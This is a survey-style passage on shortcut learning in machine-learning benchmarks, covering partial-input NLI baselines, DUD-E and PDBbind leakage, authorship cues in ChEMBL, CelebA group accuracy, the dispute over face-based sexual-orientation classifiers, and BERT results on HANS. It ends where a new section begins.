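A high score from a hypothesis-only classifier shows that a shortcut is available, but the model people would actually use is trained on different inputs and may not take it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still makes this distinction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to training a person, who has to learn the clues if they never see the premises but may learn the task properly if they see both sentences.

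To test a model that sees both sentences, researchers took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only network or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise put the girl in a green field, and the new one put her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara. A model that always followed the hypothesis would keep its old answer and score zero. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 73% on 300 such examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It therefore used the premise in most cases, but it scored only 42% when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. A simple word-based classifier with access to both sentences scored 16%. Two models trained on the same data can thus differ greatly in how much they rely on clues in the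 hypothesis.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested automatically whether models use the premise. They replaced it with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 changed its answer less often as they added worked examples to its prompt, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. The test does not detect every shortcut. For example, a model that only counted shared words would pass easily, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

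Similar scores for partial and full models are not enough to show that the full model ignores the missing part. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models. On its third round, RoBERTa models trained on this data scored 43.0% with both sentences and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone. On matched MNLI, the same two models scored 86.3% and 51.9%. The full model could therefore use premises, but the third-round examples were too difficult for it.

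### Binding predictions without the protein

Many drugs work by binding to a protein. Docking programs estimate how well a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a pocket on the protein's surface. DUD-E is a benchmark for such programs, with 102 target proteins, 22,886 known binders, and over a million decoys, which are molecules presumed not to bind. Its makers chose decoys that resemble the binders in physical properties but differ in structure.

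In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained one convolutional network per target on three-dimensional images of docked ligands. They then trained a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. Both sets had an average ROC AUC of 0.98, and the two scores for a given target differed by 0.001 on average.

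They also tested the full networks directly, by removing the protein from the test images only. The average change in ROC AUC was 0.0006. Elazar and colleagues warn against this kind of test, because a model may behave oddly when part of its usual input is missing. That would be a serious problem if the scores had fallen, but they hardly changed, so it seems clear that the networks made almost no use of the protein.

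The protein also gave the networks little extra information. Each network dealt with a single target, so the protein was the same in every image, and the position of the docked ligand already reflects the shape of the pocket. In a more informative experiment, where the protein varied, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten targets and tested them on the other 92. The average score was 0.80 both with and without the protein. Within a single target, even fingerprints, which contain no information about position, were enough to do well. A program that used them to give each ligand the label of its nearest neighbours in the training set scored above 0.9 for 97 of the 102 targets.

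Chen and colleagues describe two biases that could explain these results. Analogue bias arises because binders of the same protein tend to belong to the same chemical families. Decoy bias arises because the rules for choosing decoys may make them recognisable. One network, trained only on ligands for an HIV enzyme, separated binders from decoys for an unrelated human enzyme with a ROC AUC of 0.998. To remove the decoy bias, Chen and colleagues built new test sets in which the decoys were binders of other DUD-E proteins. The average AUC for pairs of targets with different functions then fell from 0.618 to 0.500, the level of random guessing. For networks tested on their own target, it fell only from 0.983 to 0.927. Success on unrelated proteins therefore seems to have come from recognising decoys. Most of the success within a target remained without that cue and probably came from the resemblance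 among binders.

### Overlap between training and test data in PDBbind

PDBbind avoids the problem of artificial decoys because it contains measured binding strengths for about 19,400 complexes, each a protein with a ligand attached. Researchers commonly train on PDBbind and test on CASF, a smaller benchmark that draws on the same source. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the training and test complexes by protein, ligand, ligand position and binding strength, and found that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in the training data.

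The training and test complexes overlap so much that a lookup can predict binding strength well without using the protein. For each test complex, one lookup averaged the binding strengths of the five training complexes with the most similar ligands. These averages had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured values.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already reorganised the dataset to keep similar proteins and ligands apart. To make CleanSplit, Graber and colleagues instead kept CASF as the test set, removed the training complexes that resembled it, and thinned out clusters of similar complexes among the rest. Retraining Pafnucy, an existing network, on CleanSplit raised its typical error (root-mean-square error) from 1.05 to 1.48. The scale is logarithmic, and an error of 1 means a tenfold error in binding strength.

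They also trained their own network, GEMS, with and without protein information:

| Typical error on CASF | With protein | Without protein |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDBbind | 1.223 | 1.424 |
| Trained on CleanSplit | 1.308 | 1.572 |

Graber and colleagues infer that a model trained on CleanSplit has to understand how proteins and ligands interact, but the results support only a weaker claim. Protein information reduced the error by 0.20 before the cleaning and by 0.26 after it, only a modest change. The ligand lookup still had a correlation of 0.625 on the cleaned data. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, if certain ligands bind strongly to many proteins.

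The result on the other half of CASF is more persuasive. For the 144 complexes that had no close match even in the original data, the error of GEMS fell from 1.483 to 1.367 after training on CleanSplit, although CleanSplit is smaller. The near-duplicates had apparently led the model to memorise examples at the expense of learning more general patterns.

Other comparisons also suggest that adding the second input can do little good, or even some harm. *ToxBench* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment on PDBbind in which a network given only ligands reached a correlation of 0.749, while one given the protein–ligand interactions reached 0.687. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared models on a random split and on protein families absent from training:

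| Correlation with measured binding | Random split | New protein families |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand only | 0.676 | 0.503 |
| Protein only | 0.653 | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.740 | 0.456 |

A model without the ligand has no information about how the ligand and protein fit together, but it can learn the average binding strength for each protein family. These averages help on a random split but much less on a new family. The model with both inputs did worse on new families than the model with only the ligand. This is some evidence that the model with both inputs relied on the protein features in a way that didn't generalize, which the protein-only model's score alone could not have shown.

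### Predicting activity from authorship

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) asked whether a model could predict a molecule's activity by identifying the chemists who made it. They used ChEMBL, which records the source publication for each measurement, and selected the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. They labelled each molecule with every selected author on its paper, whether or not that author had designed it.

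Their first model received a molecule's fingerprint and assigned a probability to each author. It ranked one of the true authors first for 27% of the test molecules and in the top five for 60%, while a baseline that used only how often each author occurred got 0.15% for the top five. The test used a scaffold split, so the model was not simply matching known ring structures to names. It did especially well on some authors, ranking one chemist, known for unusual ring-shaped peptides, first for 75.5% of her test molecules.

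The second model predicted whether a molecule was active against a given protein, using only the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model and an identifier for the protein. Blevins and Quigley compared it with models of the same type that received other information about the molecule, again on test sets with new scaffolds. Average precision, in the last column, also measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, and random guessing scores 0.249.

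| Input, besides the protein identifier | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Blevins and Quigley conclude that "a model that never sees molecular structure at all" can achieve much of what a simple structure-based model does on this data. But the author probabilities are calculated from the structure, and 1,815 numbers can preserve a lot of it. They checked this by trying to recover individual fingerprint bits from the probabilities with a simple linear model, and the median ROC AUC was about 0.9. They take this as a sign of how closely structure and authorship are entangled. It also means that the model given these probabilities received a good description of the molecule in another form, and may have used it to learn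 ordinary chemistry. Withholding the structure properly would require giving the model the names printed on the paper instead of the predicted probabilities.

The near-tie is also less impressive than it looks because both scores are low. Two models can score alike because neither does well, as on the hardest examples in *Adversarial NLI*. The standard deviation across the five random splits was about 0.065, sixteen times the difference between the two scores (0.652 and 0.656). A better structure-based model might clearly outperform the author probabilities.

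It is also unclear how much the protein identifier contributes, since some proteins have more active compounds on record than others. The molecular-weight model should help show this, but it includes the identifier according to the paper's results and uses weight alone according to the appendix. Blevins and Quigley also don't say whether the author model was trained on the molecules they used to test the activity model. If it was, the probabilities for those molecules could partly reflect memorization of their true authors.

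The experiment is strong evidence that a molecule's structure can reveal its author, but much weaker evidence that activity models rely on authorship. Blevins and Quigley recommend splits in which no author appears in both the training and test data, but don't report results for one. If a structure-based model did much worse on such a split than on an ordinary scaffold split, that would be better evidence of this reliance, provided the test molecules were about equally similar to the training molecules in both splits.

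## Face attributes: accuracy measured group by group

Researchers usually test face classifiers on whole photographs and compare accuracy across groups defined by both the label and the suspected cue. If the label is hair color and the suspected cue is gender, a classifier that uses only hair should be about equally accurate on blond men and blond women. One that also uses gender should misclassify blond men more often than blond women, and dark-haired women more often than dark-haired men.

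### Blond men in CelebA

The best-known measurement comes from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used standard training on CelebA's blond-hair task as a baseline for group DRO, a method that trains on the loss of the worst group. Their ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, scored at least 99.9% in every group on the training photographs, but on the test set it scored 94.8% on average and only 41.1% on blond men. These figures describe the image classifiers of the time, and *SpurLens* reports that CelebA no longer challenges models that process both images and text.

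The average barely reflects the failure because only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, so getting them all wrong would lower the average by 0.9 percentage points. The network got 74 right (41.1%) and 106 wrong. If it had done as well on blond men as on everyone else, its average would have been 95.3% instead of 94.8%.

The same numbers also give a minimum accuracy for blond women. An average of 94.8% means about 1,038 errors in total, of which 932 were not on blond men. Even if all 932 had been on the 2,480 blond women, the accuracy on that group would still be 62%. The network's accuracy was therefore at least 21 percentage points higher on blond women than on blond men. The scarcity of blond people in CelebA can't explain this gap on its own. It might make the network answer "blond" too rarely, but it would do so for both sexes.

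The network got at most one of the 1,387 blond men in the training set wrong, but misclassified more than half of the new ones. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a version with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents a network from fitting every example. This version's accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing. It is plausible that the rule the network learned works for about four in ten blond men, and that the first network got the others right in training by memorising their photographs.

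### How precise the 41.1% is

With 180 photographs, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.411 × 0.589 / 180), or 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 48%. The standard error of the average accuracy is 0.16 points. Both calculations treat the photographs as independent, but CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, so the 180 probably show far fewer than 180 men, and a few unusual faces could shift the result. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, but still far too small to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

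Training settings affect worst-group accuracy more than sampling error does. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, worst-group accuracy was 25.0%. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45% on blond men for standard training, with average accuracy above 90%. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (the penalty on large weights). Only two combinations exceeded 60%, and the best averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two runs.

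Finding that best combination required gender labels for the validation set, the photographs used to choose between settings. Choosing settings without those labels, by accuracy for blond and non-blond people alone, gave 57.5%. So 41.1% is one of many outcomes of standard training. Even the best of these results is 22 points below the average accuracy Sagawa and colleagues reported.

CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, so choosing settings by accuracy on this group is noisy. The problem is worse in smaller datasets. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods on deliberately scarce data and found that the validation set had too few rare-group examples to choose settings reliably.

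### Whether wrong labels explain the failure

Some of the men labelled blond may not be blond, in which case the test counts a correct answer of "not blond" as an error. This is a reasonable concern, because the two people who labelled 1,000 photographs for Wu and colleagues disagreed about blond hair in a tenth of them.

But label errors could explain the whole gap only if 102 of the 180 labels were wrong. The network agreed with 74 of the labels, and for those 74 to be 95% of the truly blond men, only 78 of the 180 could be blond.

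An experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* makes this very unlikely. It trained a network, with a modified loss, on about 5,000 CelebA photographs divided equally among the four groups. The network scored 89% on its worst group, so it agreed with at least 160 of the 180 labels for blond men. Many of the photographs it got wrong, across the groups, do look mislabelled. If the other 20 labels for blond men were all mistakes, and the network of Sagawa and colleagues had answered "not blond" each time, that network's corrected accuracy would be 74/160, or 46%. Label noise would then account for about 5 points.

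The estimate covers only random mistakes. If the labelling company consistently labelled men's light brown hair as blond, a network trained on equal groups could learn the same error and match the labels. Having several people relabel the 180 photographs would settle the question.

Mistakes in the gender labels have the opposite effect. If some of the "blond men" are really blond women, a network that relies on gender will label them blond, and those answers will count as correct for blond men. Its accuracy on actual blond men would then be below 41.1%. The gender label is also ambiguous. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) notes that "male" could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression, and assumes the last. That seems the most sensible reading here, since the network can only use appearance.

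### Age and makeup

Age and gender are also correlated in CelebA, where older men and younger women are over-represented. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) strengthened this correlation by leaving out some photographs, then trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. They wanted to see whether they could detect the pattern in its errors without sorting the photographs by gender.

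Their method starts from a validation set, which in the main experiment contained equal numbers of each combination of age and gender. They converted each photograph into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For each label, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate the photographs the network got right from those it got wrong. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the photographs that the linear classifier flagged as likely errors. CLIP also let them search for captions that matched the direction of the errors, and these captions also suggested that the errors were related to gender.

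The 89% probably overstates how concentrated the network's errors were. As Jain and colleagues note, a linear classifier has to use a simple rule, so it selects a more uniform set of photographs than the network's own confidence does. Their most persuasive result is that the linear classifier could predict the errors more easily when the correlation in the training data was stronger. This ties the failures to the dataset, because the researchers repeated the experiment and varied only the strength of that correlation by changing the dataset's composition.

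Earlier work had used a third pair, makeup and gender, as a benchmark. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) dropped it after examining the rare group in the test set, which contained nine photographs. In four of them, it was impossible to tell by eye whether the person was wearing heavy makeup, and three of the other five showed the same person. With so few photographs, one changed answer moves the group's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

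### Editing one attribute of a face

Group accuracy compares photographs of different people. Blond men differ from blond women in gender, but also in hair length, makeup and perhaps the shade of blond, and any of these could cause the extra errors. An editing test compares a photograph with an altered copy of itself. Let f(x) be the probability of "blond" that the classifier assigns to photograph x, and let x′ be the same photograph with only the person's apparent gender changed. The difference f(x′) − f(x) is the effect of that change on the prediction. This is better causal evidence than group accuracy because the researcher sets the apparent gender and keeps everything else the same.

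Researchers often search for a small edit that changes the prediction, then look at what the edit did. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) did this for a classifier that labels CelebA faces as young or old, using a network that can edit named attributes. It had to exclude age from the permitted edits, because the search would otherwise have made the person older.

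*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) found that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks, and that an age classifier responded to frowning. The researchers then tested the findings on a real face in front of a camera and changed the classifier's prediction. Red makeup on the cheeks could also make the smile classifier more confident that a person was smiling. Testing on a real face is especially convincing because it rules out an invisible flaw in the edited images as the cause.

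Edits found by searching can be hard to interpret when they change several things at once. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the edits that changed a gender classifier's output to "male" removed makeup, lipstick and wavy hair. Hair length could not appear among the listed changes because CelebA has no label for it.

The editing network may also have learned the correlation being tested. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) shows an example in which an older type of generator, used to add a moustache, also changed the person's gender. CelebA contains few blond men, so a generator trained on it may well darken or shorten a blond woman's hair when it turns her into a man. A classifier that used only hair colour would then correctly change its output, and the test would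 wrongly attribute the change to gender. *CounterFace* (2024), a dataset of edited faces for testing face recognition, addresses this by checking that each image is realistic, that the intended attribute has changed, and that the others have not. The checks are automatic, so their reliability depends on the programs that perform them.

Even with a perfect generator, researchers must decide which edits to make, such as whether to turn the hair grey when they make a face older. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) handles such choices by specifying which attributes cause which others. If age causes grey hair, changing the age should change the hair too, and the test measures the combined effect on the classifier. To measure the effect of age alone, researchers must hold the hair fixed. The approach assumes that they know the causal relations between the attributes, and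 it estimates the strength of those relations from the data.

An editing test could also show whether the network misses blond men because it relies on gender. Researchers would edit the photographs of the 106 blond men the network missed, making them look like women without changing their hair, and count how many the network then labeled blond. If nearly all the labels changed, reliance on gender would explain most of the errors. If few did, the cause would more likely be something about the hair or the photographs.

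### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

A public dispute about a different face classifier also concerned which cue the model was using. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a computer could predict sexual orientation from a photograph. They ran 35,326 pictures from public profiles on a US dating website through a network built to recognise individuals, then used the features it extracted to distinguish gay from straight people. Given one gay and one straight man, their classifier correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time, compared with 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

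Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming played a part, but argued that facial structure did too. A second model, given only the positions of points on the face, could make useful predictions of sexual orientation from the outline alone (ROC AUC 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women). Because people can't easily alter that outline, Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for the theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

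In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (January 2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied that the signal could come from how people presented themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, that gay men and women wore glasses more often, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches. A simple classifier using seven yes-or-no answers, on topics such as makeup, hair length and working outdoors, picked the lesbian from a pair of women 70% of the time, compared with 63% using eyeshadow alone.

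They also argued that the outline of a face in a photograph depends on the camera angle. A picture taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and they suggested that straight men more often take selfies that way. Head pose was not supposed to affect the network's output, but another researcher had found that the output revealed which way a face was turned in all 576 test images.

The survey is good evidence that presentation contains enough information to match the network's result for women. Like a high score from a hypothesis-only model, it can't show that the network used that information. The comparison also covers only women, although the network did better on men.

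Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested several of these explanations on 20,910 new dating photographs from many countries. One model received each face blurred to a five-by-five pixel grid, which keeps the main colours but almost nothing of the shape of the nose or jaw.

| ROC AUC, one photograph per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
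| Blurred to 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The blurred pictures worked as well as the facial measurements, so much of the signal must be available from colour and brightness, though the test doesn't separate makeup from skin tone, lighting or background. The outline of the face, on which Wang and Kosinski had based their argument about hormones, was among the least predictive features in the new data.

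Other results count against parts of the reply. Leuner retrained the network on men selected so that facial hair was equally common among gay and straight men, and did the same separately for glasses. The score was 0.67 in both cases, compared with 0.68 before, so the network did not need either cue. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, at most 0.16 for any one direction. But these tests controlled for one cue at a time, and a network can make up for losing one cue by relying on others. Age may be among them, since the straight men had a median age of 26 and the gay men 24.

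Leuner also ran a small real-life version of an editing test. The three critics had photographed themselves twice, changing their glasses, facial hair or makeup and the camera angle. All three models gave each person the same label in both pictures. Leuner calculates a 1 in 512 chance of this if every prediction were an independent coin toss. But two pictures of one person with similar lighting, background and clothing are far from independent, and a model that relied on any of those similarities would also have been consistent. Six photographs of three people are too few to show much about what the models use in general.

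It is therefore still unclear whether facial structure contributes anything. Photographs taken by someone else under standard conditions would test this better. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more broadly that such studies strip a social phenomenon of its context. Context also determines whether grooming counts as a shortcut. Eyeshadow is a good cue for guessing the sexual orientation of people on a dating site, and the classifier threatens privacy whichever cue it uses. Eyeshadow is a spurious cue only if researchers treat the classifier's accuracy as evidence about face shape.

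## Sentence pairs: tests where shared words mislead

CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, enough to show that a classifier does badly on them. MNLI has too few exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic for a similar check. Its training set has 261 among 392,702 pairs, so a development set of 9,815 pairs probably has about seven. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a separate test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. A model that judges by shared words gets the other half wrong, even if it scores well on MNLI.

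### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests for the lexical overlap heuristic and the two narrower rules that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI. These are the subsequence heuristic, which concerns unbroken stretches of the premise, and the constituent heuristic, which concerns complete grammatical units. In the examples below, the premise comes before the arrow and the hypothesis after it.

| Heuristic | "Entailment" is right | "Entailment" is wrong |
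|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

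The rules fail for different grammatical reasons. Swapping the doctors and the lawyer changes who visited whom. "The lawyer danced" appears word for word in its premise, but the subject of "danced" there is the senator. "The actor slept" is a complete clause in its premise, but the "if" before it makes it a supposition.

### How HANS was built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it doesn't. A template fixes the grammar of both sentences and leaves slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000. To test the three heuristics separately, they made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap examples is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and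 that no hypothesis in the subsequence examples is a complete grammatical unit of its premise.

McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, mostly people such as doctors, senators and tourists. Otherwise, a model might reject a hypothesis simply because it is absurd. For example, it could label "The book read the student" as false without comparing it with the premise, "The student read the book".

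To keep the test fair, they also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every construction the template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might misread the premise if "believed" was always followed by a person in its training data.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in its examples. For instance, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but the actor may have done so too. Models trained on MNLI still choose among three labels, and either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as correct for a non-entailed pair. This makes the non-entailed half easier, since guessing at random among the three labels would score 67% on it.

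### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. BERT, the only pretrained network of the four, scored highest on MNLI.

| | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
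|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models predicted "entailment" almost every time. Scores this far below chance are much more informative than scores near 50% would be, because a model that was only guessing would not be wrong so consistently.

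BERT's scores on individual templates show that its success on the entailed half depended little on grammar. On passive sentences, it scored 100% when the hypothesis correctly restated the premise, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It scored 0% when the hypothesis reversed the roles, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

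BERT also scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of a simple sentence, but 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". With conditional premises such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but never did so for "The lawyer danced". BERT therefore did not apply one rule to all constructions.

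DA was bound to fail on swapped sentences because it ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a swapped hypothesis from an exact copy of the premise. BERT doesn't have this limitation. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same pretrained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that BERT probably had the necessary information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it. Consistent with this, BERT, ESIM and SPINN did well on HANS after training on similar examples.

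### How people do on HANS

McCoy and colleagues checked whether HANS was simply too difficult by giving a sample of it to crowdworkers and to three linguists who didn't know about the project. The linguists were right 97% of the time and the crowdworkers 76%. Crowdworkers in an earlier study scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well. Some of its sentences are known to mislead readers. In one experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

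The crowdworkers, however, did about equally well on both kinds of pairs, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones. If they had relied on shared words, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed pairs, as BERT did (about 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed ones). Their errors look more like ordinary slips and misreadings.

The 76% figure comes from fairly careful workers. McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one of ten easy control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. The discarded workers spent about four seconds on each pair, while the others spent about nine. Including them would probably have lowered the average, but it is hard to see why it would have produced errors as lopsided as BERT's.

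### A hundred runs of the same model

The BERT scores above come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MNLI data, differing only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the label.

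| Accuracy | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The original 0% on swapped subjects and objects was therefore at the bottom of a wide range. The variation also affects comparisons between networks. On lexical overlap, even the worst BERT run scored above SPINN's 2%, so BERT's advantage is probably real. On subsequences, SPINN's single score of 6% is well inside BERT's range, so a different random seed could have reversed their order.

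On MNLI itself, any two runs gave the same label to 93% of the development pairs on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. The development set has only about seven exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic, so getting all of them right would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to a model's score. An ordinary test score can therefore be precise and reproducible but almost useless for finding out which of two rules a model has learned.

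The differences between runs seem to be more than noise around a common solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work that divided the 100 models into those that did relatively well on HANS's lexical overlap pairs and those that failed badly. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that the loss rises on the way from a model in one group to a model in the other. The paper also found that comparing the models' internal representations of MNLI sentences was enough to tell the groups apart, even though comparing their accuracy on those sentences wasn't.

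### Where fine-tuned models stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HANS to test models fine-tuned on MNLI, partly because BERT remains a common baseline. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports averages over six BERT runs, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports averages over ten. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses three training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuned versions of two much larger language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

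| Accuracy on HANS | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 100 runs (2019) | 98% | 15% |
| BERT, 6 runs (2020) | 98% | 27% |
| BERT, 10 runs (2025) | 97% | 7% |
| BERT, 3 runs (2026) | 99% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, 3 runs (2026) | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 100% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2026) | 99% | 45% |

(Some of these percentages follow by arithmetic from other published figures. For example, the BERT models of Min and colleagues scored 52% overall and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs.)

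The original finding about BERT has held up. Its accuracy on the non-entailed half varies from 5% to 27% between studies. Each figure is an average over several runs, so this is more variation than one would expect from random seeds alone. Training settings probably explain much of the remaining variation. For instance, Ravuru and Srivastava allowed up to five passes over the data, whereas McCoy, Min and Linzen used three.

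RoBERTa does far better but unevenly, averaging 81% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 30% on subsequences and 41% on constituents. It seems to have learned that word order matters, but it still often labels a hypothesis as entailed when it appears word for word in the premise.

The results for Llama and Qwen are more surprising. They have more than sixty times as many parameters as BERT and score about 92% and 93% on MNLI, yet they do worse than RoBERTa on the non-entailed half. These results don't show that size makes the problem worse, because Gao and colleagues trained on only a small part of MNLI, which would contain even fewer exceptions, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Still, a better MNLI score evidently didn't guarantee that a model would avoid the heuristic. The results are a poor guide to current models that answer from a prompt, since both language models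 date from 2024 and were fine-tuned on MNLI.

### Negation in ordinary MNLI pairs

MNLI has enough exceptions to the link between negation and contradiction for researchers to measure its effect without writing new sentences, which they cannot do for the link between full word overlap and entailment. Sagawa and colleagues, who also measured the failure on blond men, divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. BERT with standard training had an average accuracy of 82.5%, but 65.7% on the worst group.

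In the 2026 rerun by Ravuru and Srivastava, the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. BERT scored 62.1% on it and RoBERTa 71.3%. The group contains only 87 pairs, so BERT got 54 right on average and RoBERTa 62. BERT's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the apparent difference between the two models amounts to eight pairs.

A model that always took negation for contradiction would score zero on this group, so these models use negation as only one piece of evidence among others. They may rely on it less than on word overlap because it has more exceptions. In a sample of MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that only 53% of the hypotheses containing any of 21 negation words were contradictions. The lexical overlap heuristic is right in 89% of cases.

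The direction of the errors is better evidence that negation causes them than low accuracy on these 87 pairs, which may only mean that neutral pairs are harder in general. Sanh and colleagues trained a very small version of BERT on MNLI and examined the 1,000 training pairs on which it was most confidently wrong. It wrongly answered "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of those (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. Mendelson and Belinkov found a negative word in only about 15% of MNLI's hypotheses. The small model reaches just 67% accuracy on MNLI, so it may rely on cruder cues than the full BERT. But the full BERT uses negation as a cue too. When Ravuru and Srivastava had the negation edited out, its probability of contradiction fell by about eight percentage points on average.

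### Short, templated and unlike MNLI

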